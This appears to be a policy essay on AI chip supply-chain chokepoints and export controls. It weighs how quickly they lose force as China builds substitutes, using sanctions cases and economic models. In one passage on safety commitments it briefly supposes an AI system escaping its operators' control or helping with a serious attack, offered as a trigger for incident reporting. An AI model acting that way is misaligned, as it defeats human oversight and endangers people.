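# Does control of AI supply chain chokepoints lose its force as targets adapt?

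## What is a chokepoint, and which ones does advanced AI depend on?

Advanced artificial intelligence runs on specialised computer chips. Making them takes machines, factories and software that only a few firms in a few countries can supply, and most of those countries are close partners of the United States. Since 2022 the US government and its allies have used this position to keep the best chips, and the machines for making them, away from China. China has responded by building substitutes. How long does such control remain effective once the target starts replacing what it has lost? And could the countries that hold this control trade it for promises about AI safety before it weakens? Governments have been cutting rivals off from banks, cables and raw materials for more than a century, so there are past cases to learn from.

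A *chokepoint* is an input or network that one country, or a close coalition, nearly monopolises and that others cannot replace quickly. The oldest are geographic, like the Strait of Hormuz, which in peacetime carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account of how economic chokepoints arise. Banks and firms tend to connect to whichever intermediary already has the most connections, because that is cheapest and most useful. Each newcomer makes the intermediary more attractive to the next, until most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. Nobody plans these hubs as weapons, but each sits on some state's territory, and that state can use it in two ways.

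A state that controls a hub in a network can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The state can also shut others out of the network, which they call the chokepoint effect. Britain could do both before the First World War. London was at the centre of trade, finance and insurance, so British planners could see where strategic goods were going. Britain also had a near monopoly of the communications that world trade relied on, which gave it a way to disrupt an enemy's economy.

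To exploit a hub's location, a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that let officials use that authority. Farrell and Newman found that, on the internet, the US government could oblige American companies to hand over information but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both obtain information and cut countries off, provided they agreed.

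Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, sets a stricter standard. In a true chokepoint, one country or a coalition of close allies has a near monopoly, buyers can find no substitute in the short term, and the holder can seriously harm the target while suffering little harm itself. Access to the US market fails the first condition. The United States is the world's largest importer but takes only about 13 per cent of world imports, and when it raised tariffs in 2025, Brazil and China sold elsewhere and set records for total exports. Chinese medical masks failed the second condition. Americans bought roughly three-quarters of their masks from China in early 2020, but US factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Canada's reliance on the US market fails the third. Canada sends more than 75 per cent of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly redirect them,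 but heavy tariffs on Canadian goods would also have raised American fuel, power and car prices, and Washington eventually exempted most of those goods.

It is hard to judge in advance who will be hurt more when a chokepoint is closed. Analysts had assumed that Iran would not close the Strait of Hormuz, because Iran exports its own oil through it. In the 2026 war, Iran struck a small number of ships with cheap drones and missiles. Other countries' tankers stayed away, while tankers carrying Iranian oil kept sailing.

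### Denial, bargaining and safety commitments

*Leverage* is the ability to obtain a concession by threatening to withhold something or offering to restore it. A country can hold a chokepoint and never use it this way. It may instead practice *denial*, withholding the input to weaken a rival and asking for nothing in return. *Bargaining use* means using the chokepoint to obtain a change of policy, with access kept or restored if the target complies. Fishman makes a similar distinction between measures that weaken an adversary and measures that coerce one.

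Deterring a country and making it less capable call for opposite policies. If the US government wants to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, then by Fishman's reasoning it should sell China more American technology, let China's dependence grow, and threaten to cut off supply. If it wants China to be less capable of invading, it should cut off the technology now. A government that has already cut off supply cannot threaten to do so again. It can still offer to lift the ban, but the value of that offer depends on how much the target still needs the goods.

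The US government designed its chip controls to deny China the technology. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the goal as keeping "as large of a lead as possible", and Fishman classes the controls under both Biden and Trump as attrition. China could not have ended them by changing its policies, because Washington had not asked for any changes. The Trump administration has since been divided. Officials around Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, have wanted tighter limits, while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has spoken of getting China "addicted" to American chips. Lutnick's approach makes sense only if someone plans to use that dependence later.

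A government might ask for a *safety commitment*, a promise by a state or company to limit its AI development, test it, report on it or open it to inspection in order to reduce dangers to others. A modest example is incident reporting, in which a government would agree to tell others, within a fixed number of days, when an AI system on its territory had escaped its operators' control or helped someone carry out a serious attack. Testing before release is more demanding. A developer would give each new model to an outside body, which might check whether the model helps people make biological weapons, and would not release the model until the checks were complete. An inspected limit on training is more demanding still. A state would accept a cap on the computation used to train any one model and let foreign inspectors into its data centres to confirm that developers respect it.

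That last example shows why people who think about AI safety are interested in chips. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024, in work that Akimitsu (2026) takes up in *Artificial Intelligence*, that outsiders can detect computing power (*compute*, in the field's shorthand), count it and exclude people from it, and that it comes from an extremely concentrated supply chain. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and leave little trace.

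### One chip, from design to data centre

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia, based in California, design AI chips with specialised software, because each chip has billions of transistors, too many to place or check by hand. Three firms sell 74 per cent of that software. Nvidia supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models. Its rivals, including AMD, Amazon and Google, are also American. Designers rarely make their own chips. Google, for example, sets the overall architecture of its AI chip, and another American company, Broadcom, works out the physical layout and places the manufacturing orders, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

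The orders go to Taiwan, where a factory coats a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with light-sensitive material and puts it into a lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. Chemical steps turn the pattern into wires and transistors, and the factory repeats the process for each layer. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, at 193 nanometres in the best of them. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them.

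The factory belongs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes chips to other firms' designs. *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (TrendForce, 2026) puts TSMC's share of all such contract manufacturing at 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung had 5.9 per cent and SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, 5.4 per cent. These figures cover all types of chip, including cheap ones for televisions, so they understate TSMC's share of the advanced manufacturing that AI needs. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge production at 92 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2021 source, and newer factories elsewhere may have lowered it.

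A finished processor is useless without memory fast enough to supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits right beside the processor and feeds it data far faster than ordinary memory could. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists only three HBM suppliers: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. China's CXMT does not yet appear in the HBM figures, but its share of the general market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built, rose from 4 to 10 per cent in a single year.

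Packaging joins the processor and memory stacks. TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), mounts them on a common base with very dense wiring between them. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of this step at about 90 per cent, but the figure depends on which processes are counted. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, forecast that 28 per cent of 2026 capacity would be "CoWoS-like", a broader category. CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023, so customers have also sought other suppliers. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* lists the packaging firms SPIL and Amkor among them. TSMC's lead in packaging is probably easier to erode than ASML's in lithography.

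Memory and packaging limited the supply of AI chips in 2025 more than the processors themselves did. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers took more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging that year, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor output. A designer short of processors could outbid a phone maker for factory time, but there was no comparable group of other customers to outbid for HBM.

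Finally, the chips go into servers in data centres, where cloud companies rent out computing time, so someone can train a model without owning any chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together have 65 per cent of the cloud market, and Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, has 4 per cent, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Those figures cover all cloud services, including plain storage and web hosting. By Epoch AI's count of AI chip ownership, five American companies (the same four and Meta) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

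| Step | Who controls it | Share | Period and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms | 74% | 2025, Akimitsu |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (US) | about 86% | 2025, Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | July 2026, Akimitsu |
| Contract fabrication, all chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% | Q2 2026, TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%, 33%, 18% | Q2 2026, Counterpoint Research |
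| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% | 2025, Akimitsu |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle (US) | 26%, 19%, 16%, 4% | Q3 2026, Haranas |
| Ownership of AI compute | Five US companies | 71% | Q4 2025, Epoch AI |

### Which of these steps are chokepoints?

Akimitsu compares the steps on a scale that competition authorities use, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. One squares each supplier's percentage share and adds up the squares:

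$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

A single supplier with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 2,500. US agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. EUV lithography scores 10,000, CoWoS packaging 8,100, HBM 4,174, design software 2,030 and cloud services 1,410. Concentration rises from the user back towards the machinery. HBM has since become slightly less concentrated because Samsung has been catching up with SK Hynix. Counterpoint Research's market shares for the second quarter of 2026 give a score of about 3,900.

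For a government planning a cut-off, though, the number of firms matters less than the number of governments that have to agree. The three competing HBM makers all have their headquarters in South Korea or the United States, so two allied governments acting together cover practically the entire supply. Cloud services look weaker by the same measure, because the four American leaders fall well short of the roughly 90 per cent share that Fishman finds in the chokepoints governments use most, and a customer they turn away can go elsewhere. But a cloud company can see something of what its customers do and can close an account at any time, so it keeps both of Farrell and Newman's effects, whereas a chip seller gives up most of its control on delivery. A US rule of November 2026 deals with data centres.

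EUV lithography comes closest to fully meeting Fishman's standard. Chipmaking machines are also easier to police than chips. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the machines are heavy, sell in small quantities, and are difficult to transport, install and maintain, whereas factories make millions of chips, which smugglers can hide inside other equipment.

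China holds chokepoints of its own further back in the chain. It produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips require, and processes about 90 per cent of its rare earths, which go into magnets. The sums involved are tiny, and it is tempting to conclude that the risk must be tiny as well. Akimitsu shows why it is not. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price adds θ per cent to the cost of the product:

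$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p} = \theta$$

Here C is the unit cost of the product and p is the price of the input. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a 10 per cent rise in its price would add a hundredth of one per cent to the cost of the chip. But a manufacturer that needs gallium cannot make the chip without it, and cost figures do not measure the danger of losing the supply. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. A target has *counter-leverage* when it controls a chokepoint that the country threatening it depends on, and any estimate of what American controls can achieve has to account for this.

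### How export controls turned market shares into chokepoints

Until 2022, the concentration in chipmaking was mostly commercial, with few legal restrictions on sales. The exceptions began in 2019, when the Dutch government started withholding permission for ASML to ship EUV machines to China and the United States cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company. *Export controls*, laws that ban or require a license for the sale abroad of listed goods, software or services, became general in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making them. According to CSIS, the controls aimed to hold China back in AI and supercomputing by denying it high-end chips, to keep it from making such chips itself by denying it Western design tools and chipmaking equipment, and to keep it from building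 that equipment by denying it Western components.

Much of what the US government wanted to stop happened outside its territory. It could still restrict TSMC through a rule that extends US licensing requirements to certain chips made abroad with American software or tools, and every advanced chip factory relies on both. The rule gave the government the legal authority that Farrell and Newman say a state needs to use a hub, even though this hub is abroad.

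Chipmaking equipment was harder to control. Five firms sell about 70 per cent of the world's supply, and two of them are foreign to the US: ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. If only the American companies had stopped selling, Chinese factories could have bought many comparable tools from foreign competitors. Under pressure from the US government, Japan required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July 2023, and the Netherlands required them for ASML's more capable DUV machines from September. This chokepoint lasts only as long as the three governments keep roughly the same policy.

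The US soon had to revise its limits on chips. Nvidia responded to the October 2022 thresholds by making slower versions of its products for Chinese buyers, the A800 and H800. The US government banned those in October 2023, and Nvidia brought out an even weaker chip, the H20, which it sold from February 2024 until the government stopped those sales too in April 2025. In December 2024, the government had also extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese designers had been buying abroad for their own processors.

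It is less clear than the market shares suggest whether the controls harmed China much more than the countries that imposed them. CSIS stresses that American and allied firms lost substantial revenue that would have paid for research. With fewer dealings in China, they also reportedly know less about its chip industry. If so, the controls have made that industry harder to monitor. However, the chips that Nvidia made for China brought in only around 15 per cent of its AI chip sales while they were legal, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the firm's revenue kept growing without them. Shortage has helped, because TSMC's lines for advanced AI chips were fully booked in mid-2026 and other customers take the capacity that Chinese customers are barred from using. If demand for AI chips fell, the same controls would cost the companies much more, and they would have a stronger reason to lobby for their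 removal.

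## By what steps does a chokepoint lose its force?

A country that loses access to an input can hide its purchases, learn to manage with what it still has, or build its own supply. *The Decoupling Dilemma* (Tan 2025) distinguishes these responses among countries under US financial sanctions, and the distinction works for goods too. Suppose a government forbids the sale of lithography machines to a foreign chipmaker. The chipmaker could buy one through a front company. This is *evasion*, which hides a single transaction, so the next purchase will need a new disguise. It could also print finer lines on its older foreign machines by exposing each layer several times. This is *adaptation*, a routine workaround that still relies on the controlled system, because the old machines need spare parts from the foreign supplier. *Replacement* means building a separate system, in this case a domestic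 lithography machine.

The controlling government can counter evasion with better policing, and adaptation by extending the ban to spare parts and repairs. Only replacement removes the dependence, and only if it includes the components. If a domestic machine uses an imported lens, the lens becomes the chokepoint. Replacement also tends to last. Tan argues that once governments and firms have paid for a separate system and written rules for it, they are less likely to go back, even if the sanctions ease.

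### First workaround, workaround at scale, loss of leverage

The *first workaround* is the date when a working alternative first exists, however small or costly. *Workaround at scale* is the date when alternatives meet a large share of the target's need. *Loss of leverage* is the date when threatening a cut-off no longer wins concessions. The gaps between these dates vary widely. In January 2020, American factories already met a small part of the country's demand for medical masks, so a first workaround existed before the shortage began. They reached scale within about a year.

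An engineer could in principle tell from production when a target first worked around a chokepoint and when it did so at scale. Loss of leverage also depends on politics. A determined government may refuse to concede even when it has no alternative, and a threat can fail because the target can retaliate.

A chokepoint can also stop working for bargaining long before it stops working for denial. The target can refuse demands once it has enough of an alternative to make refusal bearable. Denial keeps some effect until the target has a workaround at scale, because a target that can make only a few advanced chips is weaker than one that can buy as many as it likes.

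### Why the first alternative matters most

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model the relationship between a dominant power and the countries that depend on it. Every government starts by setting taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms. The dominant power then makes foreign firms an offer: meet a demand, which may be a payment, a limit on trade or a political concession, or lose all the inputs that it controls. A firm accepts only if compliance leaves it at least as well off as refusal:

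$$V_{\text{access}} - T \ge V_{\text{cut off}}$$

Here V with access is the firm's profit when it has all its inputs, V when cut off is its profit after it loses the controlled inputs and rearranges production as well as it can, and T is the cost to the firm of meeting the demand. The dominant power can obtain at most the difference between the two profits. It can therefore lose leverage for some demands earlier than for others. A target might still agree to report AI incidents in return for access after it has become unwilling to let inspectors into its data centres.

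The size of the gap depends on how much supply the dominant power controls and how easily buyers can switch. Call the controlled share of the target's foreign purchases w. Call the ease of switching s; economists know it as the elasticity of substitution. With s = 5, a 1 per cent rise in one supplier's relative price leads buyers to shift their relative purchases by about 5 per cent. The standard way to write the buyer's overall price P for an input with several imperfectly interchangeable suppliers is

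$$P^{1-s} = \sum_i a_i\, p_i^{1-s}$$

where p is each supplier's price and a reflects how well its product suits the buyer. A supplier's share of spending equals its term divided by the whole sum. Take away suppliers with a combined share w, and a fraction 1 − w of the sum remains, so the price rises by the factor

$$\frac{P'}{P} = (1-w)^{-1/(s-1)}$$

This is an effective price: what the buyer must spend to get the same use out of the suppliers that are left.

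| Share of foreign supply lost | Price rise, s = 5 | Price rise, s = 2 | Price rise, s = 5, target makes half at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 111% | 1,900% | 32% |
| 85% | 61% | 567% | 22% |
| 75% | 41% | 300% | 16% |

With s = 5, a target that reduces the controlled share from 95 to 85 per cent cuts the threatened price rise by 50 percentage points. A further reduction to 75 per cent cuts it by only another 20 points. With s = 2, the products are poor substitutes and the chokepoint is far stronger, since losing 95 per cent of supply multiplies the price by 20. But a first small alternative that lowers the controlled share to 85 per cent then removes about 70 per cent of the price rise, compared with 46 per cent when s is 5.

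The formula covers only foreign suppliers. The measure of power that Clayton and colleagues use also counts what the target makes at home and how much it spends on the input. For a single input it comes to

$$\text{Power} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\; k\; \frac{1}{1-r}\, \ln\!\left[\,1-f+f\,(1-w)^{\frac{r-1}{s-1}}\right]$$

where k is the input's share of the producer's spending, f is the foreign part of that share, and r is the ease of switching between home and foreign versions. The paper sets β, which describes returns to scale, at 0.8, so the first fraction equals 4. If the target makes none of the input itself, f is 1, r cancels out, and the measure reduces to the logarithm of the simple price factor, multiplied by 4k. The simple formula is therefore right for a target with no production of its own.

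The simple formula overstates the threat to a target that has some home producers. The last column of the table assumes that half the target's spending goes to home producers and, as in the paper, that r is half of s. The first alternative still weakens the chokepoint most, but the curve is much flatter. Losing every foreign supplier raises the price by only 59 per cent, whereas under the simple formula the increase is infinite.

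Clayton and colleagues set s at 6 for goods and non-financial services combined and at 1.78 for finance. These are averages over whole sectors, and an EUV machine is surely much harder to replace than the average good. As an illustration, they estimate that the American-led coalition's share of Russia's foreign financial services fell from about 93 to 84 per cent after 2014, and that its financial power over Russia roughly halved. They warn that the data are poor, and part of the drop came from Russia spending less on foreign finance overall.

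A provider outside the dominant power's control, with only 10 per cent of the market, can free a small or medium-sized country from much of that power's pressure without gaining much leverage over the country itself.

The calculation is weaker for chips because it assumes that buyers can get more from the remaining suppliers at the current price. That is reasonable for a small country looking for another bank, but doubtful for a country as large as China, because a factory that is already full is little help to a customer who suddenly needs ten times as much. The alternative's usefulness therefore depends on how fast it can grow. Fishman sees China's payment system as insurance that could expand in a crisis. He recommends the same approach to rare earths, with enough supply outside China to break the monopoly but no attempt to replace Chinese production entirely.

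### Time works for the target

The measure of power also applies only after firms have had time to rearrange their production. Before then, the damage can be far greater. In *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, Elliott and Jackson (2025) consider a 5 per cent disruption to the market for integrated circuits, which is worth about $500 billion. In the long run, producers make up the shortfall at an extra cost of around $25 billion. In the short run, the shortage stops 5 per cent of the output of everything that needs chips. That output is worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion.

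They also point to evidence from past disruptions that firms could hardly substitute one input for another within a quarter but could do so to some extent over a year. In the formula, this means s rises with time even if the dominant power keeps its whole market share. If that power controls 95 per cent of supply, a rise in s from 2 to 5 cuts the threatened price increase from 1,900 to 111 per cent. Adaptation can therefore weaken a chokepoint considerably before replacement begins, though the target stays dependent. A stockpile also helps by covering the months when a cut-off would hurt most.

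### Why a threat is enough to start the process

A target can adapt before it is cut off. In the model, governments expect the dominant power to make demands and set their policies beforehand. In the simplest version, which concerns financial services, those demands take everything a country gains from having access to the dominant system. Using that system therefore leaves the country no better off than relying on its own, and it takes business from the home system, which improves with use. The country's best policy is to subsidise the home system and ban the foreign one. Every country does this, so the dominant power can no longer threaten any of them with exclusion.

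Clayton and colleagues call this result stark. In their general model, countries move away from the dominant power's inputs but don't necessarily abandon them. The reasoning still explains why governments get involved. A single bank or chip buyer that gives in to a demand ignores the effect on the whole country's dependence, so firms left to themselves will build too few alternatives.

Countries that nobody has threatened can reason the same way. China launched its own payment system in 2015, after watching the United States sanction Russia over Crimea. European governments are paying for "sovereign clouds" because they fear Washington might one day use American cloud companies against them, according to Fishman. This hedging also helps the original target, because it gives alternative suppliers more customers, which lets them lower their costs. When an input becomes more useful as more people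 use it, each departure also makes the shared system worse for those who stay, which gives them a reason to leave too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

Offers provoke less adaptation than threats do. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) compares threats to withhold a good with promises of a benefit such as aid. A threat makes refusal more harmful, so firms prepare by producing more at home. A promise makes acceptance more attractive without making refusal worse, so it changes production much less. An offer to restore a withheld good is harder to classify, because the target may see it as a promise, but the earlier ban has already given the target strong reason to produce its own.

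### Can a dominant power gain by holding back?

If the expectation of coercion drives countries away, a dominant power might do better by limiting what it can demand. In the model, it can commit to taking only a fixed fraction of the value that foreign firms get from access. A small fraction leaves the dominant power better off than no commitment, because countries keep using its system and it collects a little from each. The other countries gain too. If the fraction is zero, the dominant power gains nothing from its position, and if it is too large, countries leave as before. Clayton and colleagues suggest that bodies such as the World Trade Organization can serve as such commitments.

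A dominant power's promise of restraint is hard to believe, because once other countries depend on it, it has every reason to ask for more. By Fishman's count, every US president this century has imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of his predecessor, despite warnings about overuse from officials of both parties. Fishman therefore wants Congress to require its own approval for sanctions on more sectors of the economy, and to restrict the use of sanctions against treaty allies.

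The argument for restraint also assumes that the dominant power is bargaining, and so wants others to stay in its network in order to get something from them. A government practising denial wants the target out of the network, so promising the target moderation would defeat the purpose, although the government might still want to reassure everyone else.

### What slows replacement down

Many chokepoints last for decades despite these incentives. One reason is that users prefer the hub most others use, which is how many chokepoints formed. An alternative payment system may therefore need years of subsidy before anyone joins it willingly. The same preference can make a dominant network collapse, but only once enough users have an alternative.

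Physical goods have no such protection, but they can be expensive and slow to replace. Fishman notes that a rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to reach production. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, however, has predicted that the United States could break China's hold on the supply chain in two years. Investors also face the risk that the ban will end or the old supplier will cut its prices before a new plant has paid for itself.

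Some knowledge exists only in the people who use it. Engineers can obtain the drawings of a machine and still need years of running it and fixing its failures before it works reliably. Money speeds this up only to a degree, and a cut-off often removes the foreign technicians who could have taught the engineers.

The frontier may also move while the target catches up. If a target copies the best machine of 2022 but the original maker has since brought out a better one, the target has broken only the monopoly on the old machine. The controlled share of the newest machines is still 100 per cent. How much this matters depends on what the target needs. A bank that wants to send a payment message has little use for a better way to send it next year, but an AI developer competing with foreign rivals wants the newest chips.

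Export controls might slow progress at the frontier by reducing chip firms' sales, though *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study that found no harm to innovation across thirty firms.

The dominant power can also hold back replacement by continuing to sell. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, it may keep its export prices low so that foreign producers of alternatives never reach an efficient size. A ban instead removes the strongest competitor from the target's home market and leaves the customers there to domestic suppliers. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) report in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that Chinese firms increased their own research and development after the chip controls.

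Clayton and colleagues leave the question of how long it takes to build an alternative to future research, so their model can show which losses of market share hurt most but not when those losses will happen. Evidence on timing has to come from actual cases.

### Sudden or gradual pressure?

Fishman argues that governments should rarely tighten restrictions step by step. The target starts adapting as soon as the first measure arrives, so pressure does not grow with each new one and "at best, it plateaus." In the worked example, a government that controls 95 per cent of an input can threaten a full cut-off that would raise the price by 111 per cent. If it starts with a mild restriction and the target finds another source for a tenth of its purchases, a full cut-off would then raise the price by only 61 per cent, and the government would have gained nothing in exchange.

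A gap between steps in the US chip controls gave Chinese designers two years to buy high-bandwidth memory abroad before the controls reached it. By contrast, the US acted suddenly against ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, in 2018. Within weeks of losing its American parts, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped, and it survived only because Xi Jinping asked Trump for a reprieve.

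Statistics on sanctions seem to support Fishman. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) examined 174 cases between 1914 and 2000. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average, and failed ones lasted 8.4. Excluding the UN sanctions on Iraq, successful sanctions cost the target 3.3 per cent of its national income, compared with 1.6 per cent for failed ones. Hufbauer and his colleagues conclude that a government should impose severe sanctions at the start, because the target can find new suppliers and allies over time. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, gives similar advice based on the academic literature.

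But these figures measure how long sanctions lasted, and sanctions that lasted a long time did not necessarily lose force gradually. Hufbauer and colleagues also acknowledge that causation between duration and failure runs both ways. Governments dislike admitting failure, so they leave failing sanctions in place, which raises the average duration. Long episodes are also more likely to attract a powerful backer for the target, whose help makes failure more likely. Cases with such a backer lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with less than six for those without one.

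Severe sanctions don't guarantee concessions either. The UN imposed sweeping sanctions on Iraq in 1990 with unusual speed and almost universal support, and they were still in force more than a decade later. *How not to sanction* (2022) examines the sanctions on Iraq between the two Gulf wars and the renewed US sanctions on Iran from 2018. Both targets suffered crippling damage, but neither made any observable concession.

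So the case against tightening in small steps is good when the aim is a bargain, but the case for imposing severe measures at once is weaker. Doing so uses up the threat, and CNAS (2019) found that sanctions often have more potential to deter an action than to reverse one. A sudden cut-off also frightens other countries, which restraint is meant to avoid. Fishman's two pieces of advice are compatible if severe measures are rare and other governments can tell in advance what would trigger them.

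Sometimes a government has no quick option, as when Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to join its controls on chipmaking machines. Hufbauer and colleagues describe this as a general dilemma, because ambitious sanctions need both speed and allies, and persuading allies takes time.

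## How long did financial chokepoints hold?

Suppose a fertiliser company in Belarus sells to a customer in Azerbaijan and wants payment in US dollars. Neither side's bank has an account at the US Federal Reserve, so each keeps dollars at a large American bank, called its *correspondent*. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, JPMorgan Chase takes the money from the Azerbaijani bank's account and pays Citibank through the Federal Reserve. Citibank then credits the Belarusian bank, which pays the exporter. Bankers call reconciling such payments *clearing* and transferring the money *settlement*. The dollars stay inside American banks, so the US government can stop the payment by forbidding Citibank to deal with the Belarusian bank.

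The banks also have to tell one another whom to pay. Most of them use SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that connects more than 11,000 institutions. It has carried payment instructions since 1977 but does not move the money itself. Nölke (2022), in *The weaponization of global payment infrastructures*, describes a rough division of labour in which the European Union acts against SWIFT and the United States acts against the correspondents and CHIPS, the main clearing house for large cross-border dollar payments. A bank that loses SWIFT can still send its instructions by email or telex, though this is slow and awkward. If it loses its dollar correspondents, it has to find someone else with access to dollars or persuade its customers to take another currency.

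Ordinary sanctions bind the banks and citizens of the country that imposes them. *Secondary sanctions* extend to foreigners, so a German or Chinese bank that serves the target risks losing access to the American financial system. Few banks will take that risk for one customer. In 2014, US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas about $9 billion in a sanctions case.

### Iran

Governments first used SWIFT as a weapon in 2012. That year an American advocacy group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT of breaking sanctions by serving Iranian banks, and a US Senate committee passed a bill allowing sanctions on SWIFT. The EU banned messaging services for the banks on its sanctions list, and in March SWIFT disconnected 24 Iranian institutions.

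In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and let inspectors verify the limits. The United States, the EU and the other parties promised sanctions relief in return, and many Iranian banks reconnected to SWIFT in 2016. Nölke writes in *Infrastructural Geoeconomics* that the return of Iranian institutions to global finance was a significant part of the agreement. A financial chokepoint therefore helped to win a substantial concession, inspected limits on a dangerous technology.

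The loss of SWIFT probably explains only a small part of that result. US secondary sanctions were already deterring foreign banks from dealing with Iran, and Nölke sees the 2012 cut-off as adding to them. The EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, so Iran lost customers and means of payment at about the same time. Politics changed as well. In 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the country's isolation, and the US government came to accept that Iran would keep enriching some uranium.

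Financial pressure probably got Iran to negotiate in 2015, and a limited demand with broad support made an agreement possible. The years after 2018 give a rough test of pressure without those conditions. President Trump left the agreement and restored the sanctions, which did crippling damage, but *How not to sanction* found that they won no observable concession. Washington was using the same chokepoints as before, but it was demanding much more, and the European governments that had backed the earlier pressure wanted to keep the deal.

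European support mattered less for the cut-off itself. Moneyness, a blog about payments, describes how the Trump administration threatened SWIFT's executives with sanctions and travel bans. SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks even though the United States had no legal authority over it.

Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX in 2019 so that European companies could trade with Iran without using SWIFT or a dollar correspondent bank. It was meant to match trades so that no money had to cross Iran's border. A European company buying Iranian goods would pay a European company that had sold goods to Iran, and two Iranian companies would settle up in the same way. INSTEX completed only one transaction, for medical goods, in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. Even with INSTEX, European companies could lose their American business if they traded with Iran.

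The reversal also lowered the value of any later American offer. A government that expects the next president to cancel sanctions relief will concede less to get it, or ask for the relief first. Iran has recently asked for relief first. The US government waived some sanctions in June 2026, when The Irish Times' *US waives Iran sanctions as oil prices drop after progress on talks* (2026) reported hopes of a final deal. By November, according to Inquisitr's *Iran's Esmaeil Baghaei says talks require end to sanctions and fighting* (2026), Tehran wanted sanctions lifted and the American naval blockade ended before peace talks, and Marco Rubio said there had been little progress. After more than eight months of war, Iran has other reasons to distrust Washington, so the 2018 reversal can't fully explain this demand. The demand also implies that sanctions still hurt Iran.

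Financial sanctions still hurt Iran, even though it has found a buyer outside the dollar system. Greene (2026), in *The Hormuz Conflict and the Limits of Renminbi Internationalization*, reports that China takes the vast majority of Iran's crude oil and pays mainly in yuan, often through medium-sized Chinese banks with few links to the dollar. Iran can spend yuan in China but has trouble spending them elsewhere. Its intermediaries therefore turn some of the money into dollars and euros, at a cost reportedly as high as 30 to 50 per cent of the oil's market price. About $9 billion of Iranian funds passed through American bank accounts in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Banking Exchange's *Billions in Iranian Funds Continue to Flow Through US Banks*. That is a serious gap in the sanctions, but it is also a sign of how much Iran will pay to regain access to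 the dollar system.

### Russia

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US government proposed cutting the country off from SWIFT. SWIFT did not comply, but Russia began preparing for a cutoff. In November 2014 it launched its own messaging system, SPFS, modelled on SWIFT. It also built up its foreign reserves and created a domestic card network, Mir, so that Russians could keep paying in shops if Visa and Mastercard left, as both did in 2022.

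SPFS was at first a poor copy of SWIFT. In 2021 it worked only during weekday office hours and limited messages to 20 kilobytes (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). Around 400 institutions had joined by 2020, but only 23 were foreign banks. The Russian central bank counted 52 banks in 12 states in April 2022 and has since stopped publishing the figures, to protect foreign members from sanctions. Nölke argues that Russia only ever needed SPFS to keep working if the West cut the country off from SWIFT, not to match SWIFT.

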